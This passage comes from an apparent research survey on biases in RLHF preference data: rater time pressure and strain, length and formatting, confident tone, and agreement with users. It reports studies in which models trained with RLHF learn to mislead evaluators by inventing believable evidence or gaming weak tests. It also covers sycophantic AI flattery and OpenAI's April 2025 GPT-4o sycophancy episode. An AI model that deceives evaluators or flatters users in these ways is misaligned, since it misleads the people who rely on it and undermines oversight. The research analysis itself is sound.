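A rater who has a couple of minutes for the landlord question can see at a glance that answer A is a complete and polite letter. To judge the lease warning in answer B, she has to think about what a termination clause does and how overlooking one might harm the tenant. With little time, she may pick the letter because its merits are easier to see. If many raters are in the same hurry, they will choose the letter more often in the dataset than they would have with more time.

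This is plausible, but it is an inference. To measure the effect of time, a developer could give the same pairs and guidelines to two randomly assigned groups, one with two minutes per comparison and the other with ten. The same design would work for pay. The surveys, news reports and lawsuits don't make this comparison, and a study that gives every evaluator the same time limit can't show the limit's effect.

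Time pressure can also affect which pairs get labeled. A third of the surveyed workers with time targets skipped or escalated tasks every week because the allotted time was too short. If raters do the same with comparisons, long and difficult answers will be less common in the data than in real use, and the reward model will have fewer examples of the hardest judgments to learn from.

Recording decision time might recover some information about the strength of a preference that the label leaves out. People usually take longer over close choices, so a quick choice could indicate a firm preference and a slow one a weak preference. But decision time also depends on the length of the answers, the rater's reading speed and interruptions. A rater who has no opinion, or who is paid per item and has stopped reading, may choose fastest of all. Decision time would therefore have to be checked against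 other evidence, such as whether the rater makes the same choice when shown the same pair again.

Raters can also save time by asking a chatbot to choose, in which case the data records AI feedback as a human choice. They must be strongly tempted when a comparison takes four minutes to read and a chatbot can judge it in seconds. NVIDIA prohibited its raters from using language models, and both vendors took steps to prevent it. These rules show that the companies saw a risk, but not how often raters break them.

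### Distress that does not average out

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose a more specific link between working conditions and labels, in which raters under sustained strain come to favor answers that offer immediate comfort, approve of the user's feelings without reservation, and put off practical advice. The idea draws on psychological research in which people use their own mood as a clue when they evaluate things.

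Developers might hope that the moods of thousands of raters cancel out. They would if strain pushed some raters toward comforting answers and others equally far away from them. But if strain pushes in one direction, the average moves too. Let p₀ be the probability that an unstrained rater picks the comforting answer, δ the change under strain, and f the share of labels given under strain. The share of all labels that favor the comforting answer is then

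$$\bar{p} = p_0 + f\delta$$

Suppose unstrained raters choose the comforting answer half the time, strain raises that to 65%, and a fifth of the labels come from strained raters. The comforting answer then gets 53% of the labels (0.5 + 0.2 × 0.15), which corresponds to a score difference of about 0.12 under the Bradley-Terry model. Collecting more labels in the same conditions would make the 53% estimate more precise but would not remove the effect of strain.

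This happens even if every rater works independently. Shared conditions add another problem, because raters at one vendor, with the same schedule and the same upsetting material, may shift together. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give the example of 1,000 raters in groups of 200, where a modest correlation of 0.1 within each group leaves about as much information as 48 independent raters would give. The correlation doesn't enlarge the average shift, but it makes the shift harder to estimate. Checking inter-rater agreement won't remove the problem, since raters who shift together still agree.

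Reinforcement learning can amplify a small difference in scores. Developers usually penalize the language model for moving far from its starting point, and the larger the weight of this penalty, λ, the less strongly the model follows the scores. In the ideal case, a difference of 0.12 multiplies the odds of the comforting answer by e^(0.12/λ), which is 1.13 when λ is 1 and 3.3 when λ is 0.1.

These numbers are all illustrative. The paper contains predictions and an audit plan but no evidence that the effect exists. As Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge, most public evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderation and safety labeling. Raters who also do that work could still be under strain when they compare responses, but public sources seldom show whether the same people do both. Raters could also see distressing material in the comparisons themselves. This seems more likely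 for Anthropic's harmlessness data, where raters provoked the model into bad behavior, than for HelpSteer3, where NVIDIA removed potentially unsafe material before raters saw it.

The most direct of the paper's five predictions is that the more distressing content a rater has seen in total, the more she likes unconditionally comforting answers. Testing it requires records that companies keep private. Datasets often include timestamps, but usually not workload, breaks or what a rater saw earlier. Researchers could still use the timestamps to look for drift in the labels. If the labels stayed stable after allowing for changes in topic, model and guidelines, that would be evidence against the hypothesis.

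The planned pilot study would test only whether the measurements work. It would give 200 prompts to three successive versions of the open model Tülu 3 and measure how quickly and strongly their answers offer comfort. It could not show whether strained raters caused any pattern, especially since GPT-4o supplied preference ratings for part of the training data. A company may also have made its chatbot warm on purpose.

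Ordinary tests of a reward model could miss the effect. Developers usually check the model against labels held back from training, and if the same strained raters produced those labels, a model that has learned their bias will score well. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose controlled experiments that compare raters in neutral and stressful conditions, though these would need ethical review because they could retraumatize people.

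## Length, formatting and other visible features of the answers

Length, layout and tone are surface features, which a reader can notice without checking what an answer says. A rater comparing the two landlord answers can see that the letter is longer and neatly laid out before she reads either one. Many labels favor the answer with more of these features. Raters may like the features themselves, or long, tidy answers may tend to be better, but the label doesn't record which is the case.

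Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, searched seven datasets for such features without deciding in advance what to look for. They distinguish the preferences a dataset can measure from those its raters express. A dataset can measure a preference only if the paired answers differ in the relevant way. If both landlord answers were letters, no number of labels would show that people would have preferred the lease warning. Raters express a preference when such a difference predicts which answer they choose.

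### Finding the features

The method starts with an embedding model, which turns each answer into a list of 1,536 numbers that represent its meaning. Subtracting one list from the other gives the difference between the two answers, but people can't interpret the resulting numbers. Movva and colleagues therefore trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that reconstructs this difference from a few features. It had 32 features for each dataset and used about four of them for any one pair. Because it used so few at a time, each feature tends to represent one recognizable thing, such as emoji.

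GPT-5 then read five pairs in which a feature was strong and described the feature in a few words. A smaller model applied the description to 300 other pairs, and Movva and colleagues dropped the feature if the results didn't match the autoencoder's values. The method needs no labels up to this point, so a developer could check what a dataset can measure before paying any raters.

The last step is a regression that predicts the label from a feature and the difference in word count. Including word count keeps a feature from seeming preferred only because longer answers contain more of it.

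Movva and colleagues removed questions with an objectively right answer, such as mathematics and coding problems, and trained an ordinary reward model on the same labels for comparison. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1, the features averaged 0.672 and the reward model 0.766. Averaged over the datasets, the features' share of the reward model's gain over guessing was 67%. It was 93% for votes from the comparison site Arena (then called LMArena), but only 30% for HH-RLHF, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. A few easily named features therefore predict Arena votes almost as well as a model trained on the full text, but neither method predicts them very well, since the reward model scored only 0.716 on Arena.

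The features also resemble the reasons raters give. Some raters in the Community Alignment dataset explained their choices in writing. About 60% of these explanations mentioned at least one of the four features active in that pair of answers, compared with 33% for four features picked at random.

### Same instruction, different answers

The PRISM and Community Alignment datasets show how much feedback data depends on the answers raters are given. Both gave people the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM drew its answers from 21 language models, while Community Alignment instructed a single model to write four answers that reflected diverse values.

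The PRISM answers differ mostly in style, tone and willingness to engage. For example, one model gives information when asked about abortion and another declines. The Community Alignment answers have a fairly uniform style and differ in substance, such as whether they mention the environment or offer practical steps instead of advice about mindset. A researcher who had only PRISM might conclude that people care mainly about how a chatbot talks, when the answers gave people little else to choose between. Many RLHF datasets have the same limitation because researchers usually get the two answers by sampling at random from a model, which mainly varies style, tone and refusal.

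### What the choices favored

The table lists some of the features that predicted raters' choices. Each figure is the percentage-point change in an answer's predicted win rate when it has the feature and its rival doesn't, with length held constant.

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Arena | Headings, lists and bold text (Markdown formatting) | +19 |
| Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |
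| Community Alignment | Prose instead of lists | −48 |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| PRISM | Neutral, formal tone | +9 |
| Reddit (upvotes on comments) | Informal language or slang | +7 |

Raters favored direct answers and structured formatting in most of the datasets, but some other features had opposite effects in different datasets. Flippant jokes made an answer more likely to be preferred on Reddit and Arena but less likely in HH-RLHF. Arena's visitors voted against refusals, while Anthropic's raters preferred them for violent or illegal requests.

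The difference in instructions probably explains part of the contrast over refusals. Anthropic's harmlessness raters were looking for harm, while Arena's visitors had no guidelines and voted on answers to requests they had written themselves. In the pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, the requests were often sexual or otherwise toxic, and visitors nearly always chose the answer that complied. Few developers would train on these votes unchanged, even though they record users' own choices.

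All of these figures are correlations, as Movva and colleagues say. In Community Alignment, answers that mentioned sustainability did 34 points worse. The examples suggest that raters disliked these answers because the mentions were beside the point. One user asked for stylish outfits for a formal event and got an answer about renting clothes or buying them secondhand to protect the environment. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation, since about 75% of the raters described themselves as politically center or left-leaning.

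The regression behind the Markdown figure accounts for length but not for which model wrote the answer. If the stronger models on Arena also use more headings and lists, some of the 19 points reflect their other strengths.

A reward model can learn a correlation whatever its cause. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on the 1,000 Arena pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, then trained a reward model on the modified data. Accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would give 25%), and other scores hardly changed.

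### How much of the improvement was length

Chatbots tend to write longer answers after RLHF. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal and colleagues (2023) tested how much of the gain in reward came from the extra length. They trained small Llama models on three datasets, only one of which, WebGPT, contains comparisons by human raters. The second uses upvotes on the technical question site Stack Exchange. The third, RLCD, consists of synthetic dialogues in which a model was told to write the losing answer badly.

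On WebGPT, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens (words or pieces of words) during training. Singhal and colleagues sorted answers into bands 20 tokens wide and compared reward scores before and after training within each band. Higher scores for answers of similar length made up only 2% of the total gain on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack Exchange. The rest came from a shift to longer answers.

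Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that scored answers only on how close they came to a target length. On WebGPT, the resulting model beat the starting model 56% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary RLHF. Results on the other two datasets were equally close. However, the OpenAI models that simulated raters and picked the winners may favor longer answers. Length alone also doesn't fully explain the result. On WebGPT, taking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave longer text than the length-trained model produced, but won only 48% of the time. They suspect that the penalty for straying from the starting model prevented padding and pushed the model toward more descriptive answers.

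The WebGPT labels favored length only mildly. Always picking the longer answer would have matched 55.7% of them. The reward model matched 61.5%, but its scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length. The scores favored length much more strongly than the labels did, partly because reward models rely on easy cues when labels are noisy.

Later studies find a weaker and less uniform effect. In *PIKA* (2025), a reward model scored five answers to each of 5,000 prompts. The answers it chose were 7.5% longer on average than those it rejected, and it chose the longest answer for 30.8% of prompts, compared with 20% expected by chance. The correlation between length and score was 0.31 across all prompts, whereas Singhal and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that an older reward model favored wordy answers, while some of the best recent ones overcorrected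 and penalized them. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) again reports that, in the labels, chosen answers are slightly but consistently longer than rejected ones.

### Changing one feature at a time

Researchers can test whether raters like a feature for itself by varying it and keeping the rest of the answer the same. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues did this in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) for length, list-like structure, jargon, vagueness and flattery. GPT-4o rewrote an answer to add one feature, then rewrote that version to remove it. These two rewrites formed a pair, so any other changes GPT-4o tends to make should affect both equally. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and Bharadwaj and colleagues compared the majority choice with the choices of four reward models.

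People chose the longer version in 33.7% of pairs, while the reward models scored it higher in 60.1%. For the version with more jargon, the figures were 20.9% and 47.5%, so the reward models did not favor jargon, but they penalized it much less often than people did. People and reward models nearly agreed on structure, both favoring the more structured version in about 90% of pairs.

These results show which of the reward models' biases come from people, which a correlation alone cannot do. People prefer structured answers, and the reward models reproduce that preference fairly well. The models' bias toward padding does not come from people, who mostly chose against it when given the same pairs. The samples are small, but the 33.7% for length, based on about 90 usable pairs, has a margin of error of roughly ten points either way, which leaves it below half.

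The reward models' errors may come from their training data. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from that data, when only one answer contained jargon, raters chose it 54.4% of the time. Jargon in ordinary answers probably comes with expertise or detail that raters value. When Bharadwaj and colleagues separated jargon from these qualities, people disliked it. A reward model trained only on ordinary pairs has little way of telling whether the jargon or the qualities that come with it led raters to choose an answer.

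Bharadwaj and colleagues reduced reward models' preference for length and jargon by adding 1,500 training pairs in which the answer with added length, jargon or vagueness was the rejected one. The models then scored the longer version higher 45.2% of the time and the version with jargon higher just over 23% of the time, while their performance on a general test dropped only slightly.

In the length test, the rewriter had instructions to make the answer longer and change nothing else, so the result shows that people dislike padding, but not that they dislike long answers that contain more. The judges also worked under better conditions than many raters do. They were paid $15 an hour, had three to four minutes for each comparison, and had to justify their choice. Raters in more of a hurry might be easier to impress with length.

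### Chatbot rankings adjusted for style

Arena ranks chatbots by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to its visitors' votes, so a chatbot might climb the ranking by writing longer answers. In August 2024, LMSYS (2024), the group then running the site, published a correction. The method, which Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, describe, adds a term for style to the usual formula:

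$$P(\text{A chosen over B}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B+\gamma z)}}$$

Here r_A and r_B are the strengths of the two chatbots, z is the length of answer A minus that of answer B, divided by their combined length, and γ is the weight voters give to length. A difference of 20 tokens therefore counts for little between answers of 520 and 500 tokens (z = 0.02) but for much more between answers of 40 and 20 tokens (z = 0.33). Similar terms cover headings, bold text and lists. The fitting procedure estimates the strengths and weights together, but the adjusted ranking uses only the strengths.

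Length had the largest effect, and formatting had a much smaller one. After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially.

Later adjustments cover more features. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added emoji and emotional tone. Scale AI's competing ranking adjusts for length, formatting and loading time, according to the company's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025). Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports two further biases in votes from a new format, in which the site turns some ordinary chats into comparisons. Visitors favored the answer on the left and models from the company whose model they had just been talking to. Arena corrected for both biases in May 2026 by adding terms to the same formula.

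An answer's position on the screen has nothing to do with its quality, so removing the effect of position is an obvious improvement. Removing the effect of length is harder to justify. Li and colleagues give the example of a model that works through a reasoning problem step by step, which makes the answer both longer and more likely to be right. Adjusting for length would then treat some real quality as style. *compar:IA* (2026), on the French government's comparison site, likewise says that stylistic bias is hard to separate from genuine preference, and adds that some visitors may vote without reading both answers carefully.

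### Words that raters may favor

Chatbots overuse certain words, most notoriously "delve". Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, tested whether raters could be the cause. They asked 201 people in India to choose between scientific abstracts with and without these words. The overall result was inconclusive, but when an abstract used "delve" in its first sentence, participants preferred the version without the overused words. Juzek and Ward suspect that some participants had come to associate "delve" with AI.

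Juzek and Ward's second experiment, in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), had a better design. They compared a Llama model before and after post-training to find the words it had begun to overuse. "Nuanced", for example, went from 0.6 to 51 uses per million words. They then had the post-trained model write 500 abstracts from each of 50 sets of notes, and selected 30 pairs of abstracts of about equal length, one with many of these words and one with few. The participants came from countries in the Global South, mostly in Africa, because AI companies often recruit raters there.

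Raters chose the abstract with more of the favored words in 52.4% of 4,039 choices. This is too weak to support Juzek and Ward's conclusion that raters systematically prefer such abstracts. Their main test treats every choice as independent, although each participant made up to 20. They also fitted a model that allows for differences between participants and between abstracts, but the significance they report for it comes from comparing 52.4% with zero instead of 50%. The published figures imply a margin of error of about three percentage points either way, so an even split is within the range.

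If the lean is real, it corresponds to a Bradley-Terry score difference of about 0.1. Reinforcement learning can amplify a difference that small, but the lean does not easily explain the rise of "nuanced", the word with the largest increase. Participants chose the word-heavy abstract only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", compared with 54.5% otherwise. Juzek and Ward think the word may have stood out, as "delve" had.

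The experiment also provides a rare measure of inattention. Juzek and Ward recruited 400 people at an average of $15 an hour and excluded 158 of them for failing attention checks hidden in the text. A dataset without such checks would keep labels from inattentive participants.

### When the longer answer is the better one

A developer could reply that raters are right to favor these features. The letter to the landlord is longer than the warning because it completes the whole task. One Community Alignment rater chose a plan for a cycling trip because its list format made the route easier to read and understand, which is a good reason to prefer a list.

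Attempts to remove the effect of length support this reply. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) summarizes work by Bu and colleagues on two such attempts. Both weakened the link between length and reward but made the reward model less accurate overall. On prompts where raters wanted the longer answer, the model's failure rate more than doubled.

*Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that in pairwise choices between answers to clinical cases, the preferred answers were systematically longer, even when they were no better on the criteria most important for safety. Overall, the preferred answers tended to be less safe.

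Correlations can't show when length is useful, because length and content vary together in the answers they come from. Experiments that rewrite answers are better at separating the two. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that people still favored structured answers when the content stayed nearly the same, which supports the view that people favor layout because it is useful. Their results are evidence against the same view of padding. An average preference for lists doesn't make lists better for everyone. Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of Community Alignment's raters prefer paragraphs, and a reward model that gives each answer a single score would still push the chatbot toward giving them lists.

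Another approach is to vary length and correctness separately. *One Bias After Another* did this for reward models using school mathematics problems, whose solutions can be shortened or lengthened without becoming wrong. It tested whether a reward model ever prefers a wrong solution because of its length. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji asked crowd workers, experts and language models to rate deliberately flawed answers. Juzek and Ward cite the results as evidence that human raters value style over content.

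None of these designs measures usefulness directly. To measure it, researchers could randomly assign people one version of an answer and see how well they manage the task, for instance whether a tenant who read the longer answer avoids a penalty for leaving early. They could also show raters the same pair twice, first briefly and then with time to check the content. A rater who switches to the shorter answer the second time was probably using length as a shortcut, while one who still chooses the longer answer has given better evidence of a preference.

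## Confidence, flattery and factual error

An answer can also look right because it sounds confident or agrees with the user. Suppose answer A congratulates the user on a wise decision before giving its letter to the landlord, and the letter says firmly that 30 days' notice is enough, but the lease requires 60. A rater who picks this answer may have believed that 30 days was enough. In that case she wanted a correct answer and mistook this one for it. Or she may have liked the congratulations, and would pick the same answer again even after learning of the mistake.

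If the letter misled her, the label is wrong about what she wants, and more time or a copy of the lease should correct it. If she liked the flattery, the same label records a real preference that better checking won't remove, and the developer has to decide whether to train on it.

### What an overall rating leaves out

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested which faults a single quality rating reflects. It listed ten kinds of error that an answer to almost any request should avoid. Three concern accuracy: factual errors, contradictions within the answer, and inconsistency with information the user supplied. The other seven are harmful content, bad grammar or spelling, repetition, irrelevance, ignoring the requested format, refusing a reasonable request, and exceeding a chatbot's limits, for instance by offering to make a phone call.

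The 900 texts in the experiment were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to instructions, most of them by four language models of the time. One group of crowdworkers marked the errors in each text. A different group rated the same texts from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. Hosking and colleagues then fitted a regression that predicts the rating from the errors:

$$\text{rating} = b - \sum_{k=1}^{10} w_k e_k$$

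Here e_k is 1 if the text contains error k and 0 if it doesn't, and w_k is the number of points by which the error lowers the score. The fitting method, Lasso, sets weak weights to zero. Six kinds of error had nonzero weights. Refusal lowered the score most, while factual errors and inconsistency lowered it much less. The other four occurred in fewer than 1% of texts, so the experiment provides little evidence about them.

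Factual errors may have a low weight because raters didn't notice them, not because raters care little about truth. Only the group marking errors was told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. The marks were also less reliable for factual errors, with a chance-corrected agreement between raters of 0.64, compared with 0.94 for refusals, and a regression tends to give smaller weights to noisier measurements.

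Hosking and colleagues also included answers that belonged to a different request. Crowdworkers rightly marked these as irrelevant, but they also marked them more often as factually wrong and self-contradictory, though a mismatch with the request can't cause either error. The researchers suspect that people's quick impression of an answer influences how they judge each error.

### The effect of a confident tone

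In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues added hidden instructions that told the models to sound cautious or authoritative, or to use simple or complex language. This produced 1,500 answers. Because a change of tone might also change how many errors the models make, the researchers checked 300 answers themselves. The table shows the percentage of answers that each group marked as factually wrong, leaving out refusals.

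| Hidden instruction | Crowdworkers | Hosking and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Even if all their marks were right, the crowdworkers caught only about one in eleven errors in authoritative answers, compared with over half in cautious ones. These fractions are rough because Hosking and colleagues knew what they were testing and checked only about 60 answers per row, so each of their percentages could be off by about ten points. But the authoritative answers had, if anything, a higher true error rate than the cautious ones, and the crowdworkers marked fewer errors in them.

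The crowdworkers were asked to find errors, so the confident tone misled them. They also worked fast, earning £0.60 for each pair of answers and a median of more than £13 an hour, which implies they typically spent less than three minutes checking two answers for seven kinds of error.

A separate group's overall ratings also correlated with assertiveness (0.68), but this correlation is harder to interpret because better answers may sound more confident.

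*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports a related bias in RLHF datasets, where human raters mark down uncertain language. Models trained on these labels become reluctant to express uncertainty, and users then rely on them too much. This penalty is reasonable when the answer is well established, but not when the doubt is justified. Labeling guidelines can also lead raters to favor hedging, as OpenAI's instruction to reward "epistemic humility" may have done for InstructGPT.

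*One Bias After Another* found that every reward model it tested significantly favored a direct answer over one that expressed uncertainty, even when both were wrong. The models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer expressed uncertainty.

### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is a model's habit of seeking approval in unwanted ways, such as endorsing a user's mistake. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for its source in the helpfulness part of Anthropic's data. GPT-4 compared the answers in 15,000 pairs on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more empathetic. A regression on these features predicted the raters' choices correctly 71.3% of the time, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

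Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the best predictors of which answer won, but its effect was small. No feature changed the probability of winning by more than about six percentage points. Being truthful also helped an answer win.

Agreeing with a user is appropriate when the user is right, so *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separated valid claims from the rest. A language model judged whether the user's claim was valid and scored each answer from 0 (strong challenge) to 6 (explicit validation). The table gives the percentage of pairs in which raters chose the more agreeable answer minus the percentage in which they chose the less agreeable one.

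| User's claim | Anthropic's HH-RLHF | Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple explanation that models learn flattery because raters generally prefer agreement. This conclusion fits Community Alignment, where the overall gap is tiny, and to a lesser extent HH-RLHF. It fits Arena much less well, because the largest gap there, 23 points, is for invalid claims. Some of these categories may contain little more than 100 pairs, so the error could exceed ten points, but a 23-point gap is hard to attribute to error alone. Arena's gap also rose from 7.8 points for low-stakes claims to 16.3 for high-stakes claims, while HH-RLHF's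 fell from 12.5 to 2.9.

Arena's visitors bring their own questions, so they may be defending beliefs they actually hold. Community Alignment's raters may have paid more attention to values, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest. Neither dataset shows whether a visitor who voted for a false answer that agreed with them believed it or just enjoyed the agreement.

People seem less drawn to flattery when it is aimed at someone else. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested flattery in their rewriting experiment with 100 invented questions that express an opinion, such as whether modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques. The raters hadn't written the questions, and they chose the flattering version only about half the time. Reward models chose it at a similar rate. Three commercial language models acting as judges chose it about 75 to 85% of the time, so replacing human raters with AI feedback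 could make sycophancy worse.

An AI judge's instructions can add to the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude write rubrics for values that sound harmless. The one for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They trained a small Llama model with 20 such rubrics and with 20 that favored the opposite values. After 1,000 training steps, models trained with the first set agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases, compared with 36.9% for the second set. The gap is modest even though they had picked the 20 values as likely to cause sycophancy. Values picked at random raised the rate in some cases and lowered it in others.

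### Wrong answers that win approval

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether people can tell a persuasive falsehood from the truth. They collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. Crowdworkers chose between an answer that agreed with the user and one that corrected the user and explained why. The agreeing answer was the one that a reward model scored as most convincing out of 4,096 attempts. Five people judged each pair without internet access.

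The crowdworkers usually chose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder to spot. The reward model used to train Claude 2 gave a higher score to the answer that agreed with the user for 45% of the hardest misconceptions. Since the crowdworkers were not the users in the prompts, the agreeing answers did not flatter them. When they chose one, they probably did so because it had convinced them, or at least because they couldn't tell it was false.

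A model can also become more convincing during training without becoming more accurate. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested two small models before and after RLHF, one for reading comprehension and one for programming. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes each to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it and write their own tests.

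Wen and colleagues trained the reading model with two rewards, one from a reward model trained on Arena votes and one from a reward model trained on people's verdicts about similar arguments. For programming they had too few human verdicts, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests, which resembles how the students checked code.

| Task and reward | Change in approval after RLHF | Wrong answers approved before | Wrong answers approved after |
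|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, verdicts on arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. When the reward came from verdicts on arguments, evaluators' overall error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than random guessing. The trained reading model invented more believable evidence and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read and passed the few tests that students wrote.

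This experiment isolates misled choices better than the preference datasets do, because the evaluators had to judge correctness rather than say which answer they liked. On the reading task, they earned $3 for a right verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one. They also didn't put less effort into judging the trained models. They used the full three minutes for both versions of the reading model and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540).

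### When people like the flattery

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied people who received flattery themselves or imagined receiving it. In two experiments, 1,605 participants imagined being someone Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute, then read a reply that either took their side or didn't. In a third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot over eight rounds.

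Participants rated the flattering replies 9 to 15% higher in quality. In the live chat, those who talked to the flattering chatbot were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. They also felt 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship.

The two experiments with imagined disputes show most clearly whether the advice served participants worse, because other people had already found the person at fault. The real conflicts were ambiguous by design, and some participants may have had little to apologize for. The comparison also exaggerates the appeal of flattery. According to the preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), the other chatbot was told to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". People might well rate approval above condemnation and still prefer balanced advice to both. Cheng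 and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition.

These ratings mix liking the flattery with being misled by it. Participants often described the flattering chatbot as objective, fair or honest, and in the preprint they mentioned objectivity about as often as participants who talked to the critical one. Some evidently enjoyed the approval because they thought it was impartial. To separate the two, an experimenter could tell participants afterward that the chatbot would have approved of almost anything they had done, then ask them to rate it again.

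*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) offers better evidence that people actually like sycophantic AI. Given a choice, most participants picked a sycophantic AI over more balanced ones. They chose it because the conversation was easy and they felt understood, not because the advice was good. People who choose for those reasons aren't mistaken about the advice, so pointing out its flaws may not change their minds.

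*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) analyzed posts in which some users reported that ChatGPT's feedback became meaningless once they noticed it would validate any position. Other users continued to value the validation, in some cases as a form of therapy.

Sycophancy doesn't always make advice harmful on balance. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports an experiment in which an ordinary chatbot was measurably sycophantic but still improved people's accuracy on questions with a right answer. The experiment also found little evidence that users' choices push developers toward more distorting forms of sycophancy, which counts against Cheng and colleagues' worry that user preference rewards the harmful behavior.

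### Time, tools and expertise

If raters are misled, better conditions should help, and more time may be one of them. In Wen and colleagues' reading task, the average passage takes around 15 minutes to read at 240 words a minute, five times as long as the evaluators had. The dataset's creators got their correct answers from groups of three to five people with no time limit. But Wen and colleagues didn't vary the limit, so we can't tell from their experiment how many mistakes extra time would have prevented.

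The programming students' error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7% after RLHF, even though they could run the code. Wrong programs from the trained model could pass all three to five tests that a student wrote, whereas the benchmark averages 34 tests per problem. When Wen and colleagues used actual correctness as the reward, the model's answers improved and its wrong answers misled people far less often. An automatic reward avoids the problem for tasks that a program can check thoroughly.

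The evidence that expertise helps raters find factual errors comes mainly from Hosking and colleagues. In answers written without special instructions, they found nearly five times as many factual errors as the crowdworkers did. They may also have spent more time on each answer, so expertise alone may not explain the difference. They recommend using trained raters with incentives to be careful, or several raters per answer.

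### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers.

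OpenAI considers thumbs-up and thumbs-down data useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favor agreeable answers when they give feedback. In OpenAI's early assessment, the new reward based on this data and several other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company published no test that isolates the effect of the thumbs data, so the size of its contribution is unknown.

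The update had also passed a comparison test on a small share of ChatGPT's traffic, where users seemed to like the new model. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought its behavior felt "slightly off", but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and launched the update because users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision. The experts, whose job was to compare the model with OpenAI's written standard for its behavior, had noticed something that did not show up in the users' ratings.

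Because those users were rating answers to their own questions, unpaid and without guidelines, their clicks are closer to a personal preference than most raters' labels. The clicks still don't show which of the two explanations is right, because a user who clicked thumbs-up on praise for a bad plan may have enjoyed the praise or may have believed that the plan was good. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Measuring long-term satisfaction would at least capture the regret of a user who followed the advice and later found out that it was wrong.

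## Whether the same rater gives the same answer twice

Raters can change their answers even when they have learned nothing new, whereas a user who regrets a thumbs-up has usually learned something since clicking it. Suppose a rater chooses the landlord letter on Monday, sees the same two answers again on Thursday, and chooses the lease warning. The reward model normally learns from only one of these labels, whichever the developer happened to collect.

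The most direct way to test whether a rater has a stable preference is to ask the question again, in the same or equivalent words. Survey researchers and psychologists have used such tests since the 1960s, and their results are the main reason to doubt that every label reflects a preference.

### Answers without opinions

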